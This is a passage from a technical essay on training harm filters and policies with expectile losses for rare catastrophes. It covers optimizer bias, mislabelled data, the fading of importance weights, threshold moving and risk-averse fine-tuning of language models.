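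Adam's division by the root of the average squared gradient also biases the updates downward. A catastrophe raises this average in the same step that it produces an upward update, so Adam shrinks that update. During long periods without catastrophes, the average falls and Adam enlarges the small downward updates.

Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025) prove in *Adam symmetry theorem* that this kind of bias does not go away with more training. They studied squared error on data that take two values, with a learning rate that shrinks towards zero. Plain gradient descent converges to the mean, but Adam does so only if the data are symmetric, meaning the two values are equally likely. So even at τ = 0.5, Adam does not converge to the base rate of yes-or-no labels for rare catastrophes. The theorem does not cover other expectiles, but their gradients are lopsided in the same way.

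Dereich and colleagues show that, in a broader class of problems, the lasting error is at most proportional to (1 − β2)/M, where M is the batch size. With a batch of 32 and β2 = 0.95, that factor is 1/640. They point out that ordinary training noise usually hides an error of this size unless the learning rate is very small.

Rare catastrophes are a harder case. With β2 = 0.999, Adam averages squared gradients over about 1,000 batches, which include some 25 catastrophes in the running case. Each one hardly changes the average, and a rough calculation puts the final prediction at about 0.495 instead of 0.5. With β2 = 0.95, the average covers only about 20 batches, while a catastrophe occurs once every 40. If β1 is at its usual 0.9, the prediction then ends up near 0.2. Dereich and colleagues list β2 = 0.95 as the setting for GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3, so a developer who copied a language model's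 training settings would get the worse result.

### Wrong labels and heavy-tailed harm

Labelling harmless outputs as catastrophes distorts training much more than missing real catastrophes does. If raters miss one catastrophe in ten, the prediction that minimizes the loss in the running example falls from 0.5 to 0.47. If they wrongly mark one harmless output in 10,000 as a catastrophe, it rises to 0.67, and at one in 1,000 it rises to 0.92. At that last rate, ten out of 11 outputs labelled as catastrophes in the training data are harmless, even though a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would be excellent for most purposes.

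Clipping would suppress the gradients of examples mislabelled as catastrophic, and Koloskova and colleagues mention protection against outliers as one of its uses. But it would suppress real catastrophes equally, since they have the same label and gradient. Lin and colleagues count sensitivity to extreme values as an advantage of expectile networks over quantile networks because it helps detect groups whose outcomes vary more, but this holds only if the extreme values are correct.

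Graded scores add the problem of heavy tails, where a few harms are far larger than the rest. The bound on the mean squared error given earlier requires only that the average squared harm be finite. The same paper's stronger guarantee, that the chance of a large error falls exponentially as the data grow, requires light tails. Yu and colleagues describe a similar difference between light and heavy tails for deep networks trained with squared error to predict expected shortfall. Heavy tails can slow the rate at which the mean squared error shrinks with more data in a flexible network, though they do not in a simple model with a fixed number of parameters.

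Their remedy, the Huber loss, has the same effect as clipping each example's gradient with respect to the prediction. An asymmetric version keeps the weights τ and 1 − τ. It has the same drawback as clipping. Take the earlier example with harms of 0, 1 and 100, whose expectile at τ = 0.995 is 16.6. If the loss becomes linear for errors above 20, the balance condition is

199 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.99 × m + 0.009 × (m − 1)

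and the prediction drops to 4.0. Yu and colleagues show that a well-tuned Huber loss costs very little accuracy when the tails turn out to be light. For harm, the switching point, where the loss becomes linear, should start above the largest error that a credible score could produce and rise with the amount of data, as theirs does. With yes-or-no labels no error exceeds 1, so a Huber loss either does nothing or moves the target.

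### Critics that learn from their own predictions

A critic trained by bootstrapping also produces false catastrophes through its own errors. The expectile loss treats random errors in the predictions that make up the targets the same way as real variation in harm.

Suppose the true future harm is zero everywhere, but the critic's prediction for the next situation is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. With squared error, these mistakes average out. At τ = 0.9, the expectile of +0.1 and −0.1 is 0.08, so the critic predicts 0.08 of harm where there is none. The prediction one step earlier uses that inflated value as its target and adds another 0.08. After ten steps the total is about 0.8. In general, each step adds the size of the error times 2τ − 1, so at τ = 0.9999 it adds nearly the full 0.1.

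*QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids bootstrapping to keep errors from compounding. The system learns to reach goals from recorded robot data. A separate network first estimates how likely each recorded action is to lead to the goal, based on the situations that actually followed it. An expectile loss then picks out the best of these estimates for each situation, as in implicit Q-learning. On the six Ant Maze tasks, *QHyer* scored 483.4 in total, against 378.0 for implicit Q-learning, which does bootstrap. The two systems also use different network designs, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from dropping bootstrapping. Where complete records exist, a harm critic can also avoid bootstrapping by training on the total harm that actually followed each action.

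### Comparing losses in deep networks

Lei and colleagues also ran one of the few direct comparisons of squared, quantile and expectile loss inside the same deep network. Expectile loss did best and varied least between training runs, followed by quantile loss and then squared error. They attribute the quantile loss's weaker results to its kink, which makes training oscillate once many errors are close to zero. The gap between the quantile and expectile versions was widest on a task in which a robot arm moves two cubes. Squared error did worst because it learns the average of good and bad attempts, which does not identify the best one.

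The results are evidence that deep networks can train smoothly with the expectile loss. They are weaker evidence about rare harm, because the score was the chance of success and the aim was to find the best recorded action. The asymmetry was also mild. Performance improved as the level rose from 0.5 to 0.9, was best between 0.9 and 0.95, and got worse at more extreme levels, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the loss concentrating on too few examples. On a harm scale, 0.9 and 0.95 become τ = 0.1 and 0.05. These settings weight one side nine to 19 times as heavily as the other, while the running case needs a ratio of 9,999.

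The best expectile level also seems to vary between tasks. The paper recommends 0.9 for its less varied data in the discussion, but lists 0.99 for the same data in its table of settings. In a small grid world where the true maximum was known, predictions trained at 0.99 explained 99.5% of its variation, compared with 78.1% at 0.5, which is squared error. This is consistent with strong asymmetry being the right target and noise making it work less well in larger problems.

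### Remedies, in the order to try them

The first is to oversample catastrophes and correct the weights. Suppose the training program draws catastrophes 1,000 times as often as they occur, so that they make up 10% of examples. To keep the target at 0.5, it divides each catastrophe's weight by 1,000 and each harmless example's weight by 0.9, since harmless examples are now slightly rarer. The ratio of the two weights falls from 9,999 to about 9, so the program can train on the enriched data at τ = 0.9.

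Oversampling catastrophes also improves nearly everything else. The curvature at the optimum rises from 0.0004 to 0.36, and a batch of 256 contains about 26 catastrophes, as many as an ordinary batch of 256,000. Gradients averaged over such a batch are much closer to symmetric, so Adam and batch clipping do less harm. Capping each example's gradient at 0.1 is still a mistake, because it moves the target to 0.056. The case for oversampling rests on this arithmetic and on Elkan's proof that resampling and reweighting are equivalent, not on a trial with expectile networks.

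Oversampling adds no new information. If the developer has only 25 distinct catastrophes, the typical error stays near 0.05 however often the program repeats them, and a large network may memorise them. The correction must also use the true base rate, which needs a separate estimate if the catastrophes came from a red team.

The next thing to try is raising τ gradually, which takes little extra work. The network first learns the ordinary mean, where the curvature is 1, and then moves up through weight ratios of 10, 100, 1,000 and 9,999. In the running example, the correct prediction rises from 0.0001 to about 0.001, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.5. Spacing the stages by weight ratio makes more sense than spacing them by τ, because almost all of the change happens between τ = 0.99 and τ = 0.9999.

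With yes-or-no labels, many networks compute the log-odds and convert them to a probability with an S-shaped function. The expectile's odds are the mean's odds multiplied by the weight ratio, here 9,999. Adding log(9,999), or 9.2, to the log-odds therefore turns a correct mean into a correct expectile for every input. A developer can train at τ = 0.5, add 9.2 to the last layer's constant term and continue training at the final τ. This schedule should help the network get close to the solution, but it does not reduce the noise at the final τ.

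Robust variants come third because each can change what the model is trained to estimate. They are worth using when the data contain clearly impossible scores or when training diverges without them. *U-Clip* is the safest clipping option because it delays large gradients instead of discarding them. For graded harm, Yu and colleagues' proofs support a Huber loss with a high and growing switching point, although those proofs concern expected shortfall.

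Larger batches come last because they take the most compute. An ordinary batch needs 10,000 examples to contain one catastrophe on average, and about 46,000 for a 99% chance of containing at least one. Larger batches reduce the bias from Adam, in inverse proportion to batch size according to Dereich and colleagues' bound, and the variance that causes the bias from batch clipping. But an accurate estimate still requires 250,000 examples, whatever the batch size.

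### What failure looks like in the training curves

At high τ, the average loss can appear to have converged even though the network has learned nothing about catastrophes. In the running case, a network that predicts 0 for everything has an average loss of 0.0001, and the best possible loss is 0.00005. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that the root-mean-square error of the predictions can be as large as √(excess loss / (1 − τ)), where the excess loss is the average loss minus the best possible loss. This limit is 1.4 times the square root of the excess loss at τ = 0.5 and 100 times at τ = 0.9999.

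It helps to plot the loss and the average prediction separately for catastrophes and harmless outputs. Another useful curve is the share of the total absolute error that comes from underestimates, the check described earlier. That share should be 0.01% here. With each gradient capped at 0.1, it would be 0.19%, 19 times the correct value, even though the loss curve had gone flat.

| What the curves show | Likely cause | What to try first |
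|---|---|---|
| The average loss falls quickly and stays flat, while predictions for known catastrophes remain near zero | The network has learned only the harmless outputs | Oversampling |
| The loss is close to zero with tall spikes, and predictions jump at each spike and then drift down | Few batches contain a catastrophe, and the learning rate is too high for them | Oversampling, then a lower learning rate |
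| All curves are flat, but underestimates exceed their share of the absolute error | Clipping has moved the target | A higher cap, or *U-Clip* |
| The final predictions change when only β2 or the batch size changes | Bias from Adam | β2 = 0.999, or oversampling |
| A few examples keep a very high loss while predictions for similar outputs creep up | Wrong labels | Checking those examples by hand |
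| A critic's average prediction keeps rising while the recorded harm does not | Bootstrapping compounds the critic's errors | Training on recorded totals, or a lower τ |
| The loss on training catastrophes falls to zero while the loss on held-out ones rises | The network has memorised its few catastrophes | More distinct catastrophes |

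## When heavier weights do not improve what a network learns

An asymmetric loss makes underestimates of harm smaller by allowing larger overestimates. But a large network can often fit every training example exactly, which is called interpolation, and then there are no training errors left for the loss to weight. Most studies of this problem used weighted classification losses and found that the weights stop mattering if training goes on long enough. Newer work suggests that heavy weights can also make a network worse long before that.

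### Three data points

Suppose three situations, numbered 1, 2 and 3, have recorded harms of 0, 0 and 10. No straight line passes through all three points, so a model that predicts harm with a line must make errors, and τ determines which ones. The parabola 5(s − 1)(s − 2), where s is the situation's number, passes through all three.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
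| Recorded harm | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Best line at τ = 0.5 | −1.67 | 3.33 | 8.33 |
| Best line at τ = 0.9 | −0.26 | 4.74 | 9.74 |
| Best parabola at any τ | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Raising τ lifts the whole line by 1.40. The parabola has zero loss at every τ between 0 and 1, so no other curve can have a lower loss. The parabola predicts 3.75 halfway between situations 2 and 3, whatever the weights.

A neural network can usually fit the training points with zero loss in many ways. Its starting parameters and the path that training takes determine which fit it reaches. The loss weights could still affect that path, so the three points alone don't show whether heavier weights change what the network learns.

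Interpolation also makes the network predict the outcome observed for a training prompt instead of the prompt's expectile. If a prompt leads to a catastrophe once in 10,000 outputs, its expectile at τ = 0.9999 is 0.5. But if the training data contain only one output for that prompt, and it is harmless, a network that fits the data exactly predicts 0.

### How the weights fade in classification

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs rose with the relative weight on dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), it no longer did. For an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label.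 Among networks with identical class weights but different random starting points, the figure was 78%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first compares majority votes of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness, but the class weights seem to have affected the labels no more than the random starting point did.

The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise sentence pairs with the same meaning. With the most extreme weights, the predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four epochs, so the weights would still have had an effect when training stopped.

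Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the fading for losses with an exponential tail, which include cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Let u be an example's margin, meaning how far its prediction lies on the correct side of the boundary. For large u the loss is roughly exp(−u), and a weight w turns it into

w · exp(−u) = exp(−(u − log w))

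A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5. Once the network has separated the classes, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by making the parameters larger, so the margins grow without limit and a fixed shift of 5.5 becomes negligible. The examples closest to the boundary dominate the loss, and training moves the boundary as far from them as possible.

Xu and colleagues prove that when a linear boundary can separate the classes, the weights change how fast a linear classifier trains but not the final direction of its boundary. Their bound on the distance from that direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so going from 1,000 steps to a million only halves it. If no linear boundary separates the classes, the weights permanently affect the result.

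### The same result for squared error

The expectile loss is a form of squared error, which reaches zero at finite parameters, so the argument about growing margins does not apply. The result that does is in Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss.)

The proof starts with a linear model that has more parameters than training examples. The gradient of one example's squared error is a multiple of that example's input. Weighting the example changes the size of the gradient but not its direction, so every update is a linear combination of the same inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, exactly one set of parameters reachable from a given starting point fits all the data. Training from that point that drives every error to zero therefore ends at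 the same parameters with or without weights.

Because the proof allows weights that change at every step, it covers the expectile loss, whose weight switches between τ and 1 − τ when an error changes sign. It also covers methods that keep shifting weight towards the worst examples, so replacing the expectile with expected shortfall would not avoid the problem.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, where weighted and ordinary training give nearly the same prediction on any new input. Their bound on the difference halves each time the network becomes 16 times wider. This version assumes that the weights on training examples settle to fixed values, which may not happen with an expectile loss if errors keep changing sign. The extension to expectile networks is therefore plausible but unproved. The theory also describes networks whose internal features barely change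 during training, unlike those of many practical networks.

The demonstration used only a linear model with 784 parameters, trained with squared error on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. Training converged to the same parameters whether the examples were unweighted, given fixed weights, or given weights that were adjusted during training.

### Newer tests

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights of up to 128 to 1. The effect of the weighting had disappeared by about epoch 230. Vo also made one class up to 16 times rarer by removing images, and found that weighting did not correct the resulting bias.

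Graded costs did not work much better. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) gave each example its own cost, such as how strongly raters agreed that an online comment was toxic. They tried weighting the loss by cost, sampling high-cost examples more often, and predicting the signed cost directly with squared error. The benefits were inconsistent across text, images and medical tables.

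This may be partly because ordinary training already gets the clear cases right. On the toxic comments, a simple classifier misclassified 5.3% of examples, but these accounted for only 1.8% of the total cost. Rare catastrophes may leave more room for improvement because they can be both costly and hard to recognise.

These results all come from supervised learning, where each example has a fixed label. In the offline reinforcement learning experiments described earlier, the expectile level clearly changed what deep networks learned. The function fitted with the expectile loss in those experiments takes the situation as input but not the action, so similar inputs have different target values. Those values also change during training, and both conditions make exact fitting much harder. Kimura and Hino (2024) wrote in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that researchers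 did not yet understand how weighting behaves in large language models.

### Getting the effect back

Early stopping is the easiest remedy. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network with cross-entropy on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, it distinguished the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

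They explain this with a simplified network trained on squared error. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the network takes √R times as long to tell the rare classes apart as to tell the common ones apart, or 100 times as long when R = 10,000. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency almost remove this delay. The slowest distinction then takes at most 41% longer to learn than the fastest, for any R, and the weights don't change what the network finally learns.

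The drawback of early stopping is that the effective asymmetry depends on the stopping time as well as τ. A network trained at τ = 0.99 for 20 epochs may behave quite differently from one trained at the same τ for 200, so a developer has to choose τ and the stopping time together, using held-out data that contain enough catastrophes. Zhai and colleagues also cite tests on real applications in which reweighting with early stopping brought no significant improvement.

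Regularisation, which penalises large parameters, prevents an exact fit. Suppose a single parameter m is the prediction for one catastrophe with harm 1, and training minimises

τ · (1 − m)² + λ · m²

The solution is m = τ/(τ + λ), where m is the model's estimate and λ is the strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty of λ = 0.01, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.9999 only moves m from 0.98 to 0.99. With λ = 1, the same change raises m from 0.33 to 0.50. τ then has a larger effect, but the model's estimate for a catastrophe that is certain to occur is at most half the true value.

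Zhai and colleagues prove a general version for wide networks. If the training error stays below ε, the regularised network's predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. So the weights can matter only if regularisation makes the training fit clearly worse. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the penalty then determines how much the weights count, and nobody has a principled way to set that strength. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the weights' effect in their tests. In Vo's replication, the penalty on large parameters helped when the classes were balanced but not when one was rare.

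The most direct remedy is to collect several outcomes for each input. If the same prompt appears with both harmless and catastrophic outputs, a predictor that sees only the prompt can't fit them all, so the expectile loss again has a spread of outcomes to summarise. But this takes a lot of labelling when catastrophes are rare. To see a one-in-10,000 catastrophe about once per prompt, a developer needs around 10,000 labelled outputs for each prompt, or ten million for 1,000 prompts.

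New examples of catastrophic outputs also help in a way that duplicates of existing examples do not. Byrd and Lipton found that removing images from one class changed the network's predictions, and that weighting could not undo the change. Oversampling adds no new points to fit, so an interpolating network can learn the same function as it would without oversampling.

For classification, a developer can also change the tail of the loss. Zhai and colleagues discuss a loss that falls as 1/u for large margins u instead of exp(−u). An example with a weight of 4 then needs four times the margin to reach the same loss as an example with a weight of 1, and this ratio doesn't shrink as margins grow. In a test on the same six images, the gap between weighted and ordinary training kept growing and passed 0.22, compared with about 0.06 for the standard loss. This method doesn't work for squared error,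 which has no such tail.

### Choosing well and learning well

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found a different problem that does not depend on interpolation. They compared two ways of making an image classifier treat one class as 99 times as important as the others. One was to weight the cross-entropy loss. The other was to train without weights, then multiply the important class's predicted probability by 99 and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1.

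The experiments used a deep convolutional network on chest X-rays and a vision transformer, a more recent design, on CIFAR images. The table gives averages over five runs, with each run scored at its best point in training. Lower is better for the weighted loss, and higher is better for the decision score, which gives more credit for correct answers on the important class.

| Important class | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: adjusted afterwards | Decision score: weighted training | Decision score: adjusted afterwards |
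|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Neutral training followed by an adjustment gave a lower weighted loss in every case than training on the weighted loss itself. Decisions improved less, and not at all for two of the X-ray classes. The adjustment is essential, because without it neutral training did worse than weighted training.

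The fading influence of the weights can't explain the X-ray results, because the best results came within the first ten epochs and, for pneumonia, the adjusted network was ahead at every epoch of every run.

Autor and colleagues explain the result with a model from economics. They treat the network as doing two jobs, learning a probability q for each image and choosing the prediction that minimises the loss given q. The weights change the choice correctly. But with weights of 99 to 1, the best prediction is already 0.92 when q is 0.1, and it rises only to 0.99 when q is 0.5. Telling these two kinds of image apart therefore barely lowers the loss, so the gradient for learning to do so is small.

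The same reasoning works for the expectile loss with yes-or-no labels. For a group of outputs with catastrophe probability q, the lowest possible average loss is

τ(1 − τ) · q(1 − q) / (τq + (1 − τ)(1 − q))

Suppose two groups are equally common and the network at first gives both the same prediction. Learning to tell them apart removes this share of the loss:

| Probabilities in the two groups | Share removed at τ = 0.5 | Share removed at τ = 0.99 |
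|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 19% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% and 3% | 1.4% | 32% |

At τ = 0.99, the filter should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe. The asymmetric loss gives little reward for distinguishing 10% from 50%, since the filter should flag both, and a large reward for distinguishing 0.1% from 3%, since it should flag only the second. This seems to favour the asymmetric loss for rare catastrophes. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and think it could be better where early learning is very easy.

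Their own data give a reason not to rely on this, since weighted training did worse even though pneumonia appeared in only 0.3% of the training images. One possible reason is that networks learn in stages, and the features that separate 10% from 50% are a step towards the finer ones. Noisier gradients under heavy weights may also have contributed. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise, because neutral training would then do better even without the adjustment.

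It is uncertain how far the result extends to harm filters. The experiments used cross-entropy and many classes, whereas a yes-or-no harm filter has only two. Autor and colleagues note that earlier two-class studies found the recipes closer to equal.

### Asymmetric training or a moved threshold

With yes-or-no labels, training at τ = 0.5 and then lowering the alarm threshold should give the same flags as asymmetric training, provided there is unlimited data and the network can represent any function.

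Moving the threshold avoids the badly conditioned training that a τ near 1 causes, and if the cost of a false alarm changes, the developer only has to change one number. *From Data to Decision* (2025), a study of failures in optical networks, extends the method to several kinds of failure by giving each its own costs and threshold. A harm filter could likewise use separate costs and thresholds for phishing and weapons.

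It also needs accurate small probabilities. A threshold of 0.00005 is of little use if the network can't distinguish a risk of 0.00001 from one of 0.0001, and a network that has memorised its training data may be badly overconfident on new inputs. The developer can correct systematic overconfidence using held-out data, but that data must again contain enough catastrophes. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) argues for weighting instead, because it often makes 0.5 a suitable threshold, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one. In its example on liver damage from drugs, the two approaches had the same accuracy, 0.70, and the unweighted model's probabilities were slightly more accurate. The classes there were only mildly unbalanced, so the example is weak evidence about rare harm.

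Asymmetric training has an advantage when a network's capacity is limited. Suppose three equally common groups of outputs have catastrophe probabilities of 0.1%, 3% and 50%, and a small network can give only two different predictions. The network minimizes its loss at τ = 0.5 by giving the first two groups the same prediction, and at τ = 0.99 by giving the last two the same prediction. A filter meant to catch outputs with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe should flag the last two groups and pass the first. The network trained at τ = 0.5 can't do this at any threshold, because its predictions for the first two groups are identical.

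Vo saw a similar contrast in a simple test with two crescent-shaped groups of points. The weights permanently moved the boundary of a linear classifier, which could not separate the groups, but did not affect the final boundary of a small neural network that could. The weights can also keep their effect when only the last layer of a large network is retrained, because there may then be fewer parameters to train than examples. However, that layer has to use features that the network learned earlier for other purposes. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose the weights in this setting.

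For yes-or-no labels, then, the sensible baseline is to train at τ = 0.5 and move the decision threshold, and an asymmetric loss should have to beat it on held-out data. A developer can also check whether τ has any effect by training two networks from the same starting parameters, one at τ = 0.5 and one at τ = 0.99, and comparing their log-odds on held-out inputs. If both have learned their targets, the gap should be about log 99, or 4.6. A gap near zero suggests that the loss weights have lost their effect.

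Graded harm is different because the mean does not determine the expectile. As shown earlier, the two can rank situations in opposite orders, and no threshold on the mean can reverse that. The network can still be trained without the weights if it learns the probability of each of several harm levels, such as 0, 1, 10 and 100. A short program can then solve the balance condition for any τ. This method needs reliable probabilities for the rarest levels, and the choice of levels limits its precision.

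Adjusting the final output of a critic trained on means can't reproduce a critic that applies an expectile at every step, because the mean-trained critic has already averaged the bad outcomes with the others at each step.

A policy that generates text has no alarm threshold to adjust. A developer can filter its outputs and adjust the filter's threshold, but the policy will still produce the same outputs at the same rates. To make the policy produce catastrophic outputs less often, the developer has to change its training objective.

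## Training policies and language models on the tail of their own outputs

A harm predictor has no effect on the outputs it scores, so raising τ only raises its predictions. A policy produces the outputs, so if training lowers the expectile of its harm, the bad outputs have become rarer or milder.

The earlier system causes harm 1 in 0.9% of cases and harm 100 in 0.1%, and its expectile at τ = 0.995 is 16.6. Halving the probability of the worst harm lowers the expectile to 9.1, and halving its severity lowers it to 8.3. Either change lowers the mean from 0.109 to 0.059, whereas minimising the expectile slightly favours making the worst harm milder over making it rarer.

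The policy has to minimise the expectile itself, not the expectile loss. The loss measures how poorly a single number fits a spread of harms, so a policy that always caused a harm of 10 would have a loss of zero.

### The gradient of an expectile

The expectile has no explicit formula to differentiate, but the balance condition defines it, and that is enough. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* derives the gradient this way. Let e be the expectile of the policy's harm x, and define

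b(u) = τ · u if u is positive, and (1 − τ) · u otherwise

The balance condition is then E[b(x − e)] = 0. It must still hold when the policy's parameters change slightly, and such a change affects the left side in two ways.

One is that some outputs become more likely and others less. Let g be the gradient of an output's log-probability with respect to the parameters, so moving the parameters in the direction of g makes that output more likely. With e held fixed, the left side changes at the rate E[b(x − e) · g].

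The other effect is that e itself moves. Let k be the slope of b, which is τ for outputs above the expectile and 1 − τ for those below it. Raising e by a small amount lowers the left side by E[k] times that amount. The two effects must cancel, so

gradient of e = E[b(x − e) · g] / E[k]

The derivation assumes that harm equals e with probability zero, because b has a kink there. At τ = 0.5 the formula reduces to E[(x − mean) · g], which is the gradient that REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, uses with the mean as its baseline.

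### One update by hand

Suppose the policy produces ten outputs, six with harm 1, three with harm 4 and one with harm 10. At τ = 0.9 the balance condition for the sample is

9 × (10 − e) = 6 × (e − 1) + 3 × (e − 4)

which gives e = 6. The output with harm 10 gets the weight b = 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Each output with harm 4 gets −0.2, and each with harm 1 gets −0.5. The average of k over the ten outputs is 0.18, and dividing by it gives the final weights, shown here next to those for the ordinary mean:

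| Harm | Number of outputs | Weight when lowering the mean | Weight when lowering the expectile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| 4 | 3 | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| 10 | 1 | +7.2 | +20 |

The program multiplies each output's g by its weight, averages the results, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. This makes outputs with positive weights less likely and outputs with negative weights more likely.

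Lowering the mean discourages an output with harm 4, because it is worse than average, but lowering the expectile encourages it as an alternative to harm 10, because it is better than the expectile. Once the worst outputs are gone and only the other nine remain, the expectile falls to about 3.5, and the policy starts to avoid harm 4 as well.

With yes-or-no harm scores there is no middle category to disagree about. If p is the policy's probability of a catastrophe and w is the weight ratio, the gradient of the expectile is the gradient of the mean multiplied by

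w / (1 − p + w · p)²

At τ = 0.9999 this factor is about 0.01 when p is 10%, 2,500 when p is one in 10,000, and 9,800 when p is one in a million. A policy trained on harm alone would therefore move in the same direction as it would if trained on the mean, but in steps of a different size. The factor matters when training also rewards usefulness, because it determines how much usefulness the policy will give up to avoid a catastrophe. A developer could get much the same trade-off by applying a large fixed penalty to each catastrophe.

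### Results on simulated robots

The researchers tested the paper's algorithm, expectile-sensitive policy gradient (ESPG), on a small problem with a known answer. At each of three steps, an agent chose between an action with an average cost of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a steadier one with an average cost of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With two steps left, taking the steadier action twice is the better plan when τ is about 0.77 or higher. ESPG found the best plan at every value of τ they tried.

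They then trained small networks on three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Reacher is a robot arm that has to touch a target, Hopper is the one-legged robot from the earlier sections, and Inverted Pendulum balances a pole on a cart. The comparison methods were REINFORCE, a method that penalises variance, and one that minimises expected shortfall. The table gives the 0.9 expectile of cost, where cost is the negative of reward and lower is better:

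| Method | Reacher | Hopper | Inverted Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 31.69 | −242.93 | −981.30 |
| Variance penalty | 23.23 | −354.22 | −986.08 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 10% | 31.39 | −251.50 | −787.05 |
| ESPG, τ = 0.9 | 22.97 | −671.76 | −996.06 |

ESPG did best on all three tasks, although it beat the variance penalty by only 0.26 on Reacher. Expected shortfall may have done poorly because the batches were small. Each update used 16 episodes on Reacher and Hopper and 30 on Inverted Pendulum. The worst 10% of 16 episodes is only one or two, so expected shortfall had little data for each update, whereas an expectile update uses every episode.

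On Hopper, ESPG's average reward across test episodes was 1,055, with a standard deviation of 656. REINFORCE averaged 340, with a standard deviation of 130. The researchers attribute the spread to the task, on which well-established algorithms also vary a lot, and they note that REINFORCE never learned a reasonable way to hop. That explanation is plausible, but tripling the average while quintupling the spread is mostly evidence that ESPG learned to hop better, rather than that it reduced bad outcomes.

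The average reward also improved on the other two tasks. The researchers have no theoretical explanation for this, but they suspect that giving more weight to high-cost episodes helped learning in general. On Reacher, the mildest setting, τ = 0.65, gave the best average reward.

None of these experiments tests rare catastrophes. The highest τ was 0.9, which gives a weight ratio of 9, and robots in training fall over often enough that ordinary batches include falls.

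### What changes when τ is close to 1

The paper bounds the mean squared error of the estimated gradient. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of episodes in the batch, but as τ approaches 1 it grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − τ)⁴, and one of its terms grows as 1/(1 − τ)⁶. Raising τ from 0.9 to 0.9999 multiplies the bound by at least a trillion. The true error could be far smaller, as with the paper's bound for estimating the expectile itself. The proof assumes that costs vary continuously, so it does not cover yes-or-no labels.

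Suppose one output in 10,000 is catastrophic, τ = 0.9999, and each batch contains 16 outputs. About 624 batches in 625 contain no catastrophe. Every harm value in these batches is 0, so the expectile and all the weights are 0, and the policy does not change.

In the remaining batches, one catastrophe among 16 outputs looks like a risk of 6%, which puts the batch's expectile at 0.9985. The factor from the formula above is then 0.026, but at the policy's true risk it would be 2,500, so the update is about 100,000 times too small. The researchers acknowledge that their gradient estimate is biased and show that the bias disappears as batches grow, but at this τ that takes batches of tens of thousands of outputs.

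Estimating e and the average of k from a long history of outputs instead of the current batch should help. With the correct values, e = 0.5 and an average k of 0.0002, a catastrophe gets a weight of 2,500 and each harmless output gets −0.25, so the weights balance over 10,000 outputs. The policy would have to change slowly enough for the history to stay relevant, much as Luo and Delage needed a quantile critic that learned faster than everything depending on it. Nobody seems to have tried this with an expectile objective.

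### Language models have no direct test yet

A brief search found no study that trains a language model with an expectile loss to make harmful outputs rarer, but one may exist.

Implicit language Q-learning, which Snell and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the expectile loss with language models. It adapts implicit Q-learning, so it uses the expectile to estimate the value of the best choices in recorded text, not to avoid rare harm.

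The closest evidence comes from work on expected shortfall, quantiles and exponential weighting. Most of this work builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a reward model, a network trained to imitate human ratings. RLHF normally maximises the average score, minus a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

### Fine-tuning on the worst outputs

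*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) changes RLHF by updating the model only on the lowest-scoring outputs in each batch. The paper tests the method on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (six billion). In one task, the model had to continue the start of a film review positively. In two others, it had to continue the start of a possibly toxic comment without toxicity.

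Training started from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. It used whole batches at first, then dropped a steadily larger share of the better outputs until only the chosen worst fraction remained. The schedule includes better outputs early on because a model trained only on its failures may never learn what success looks like.

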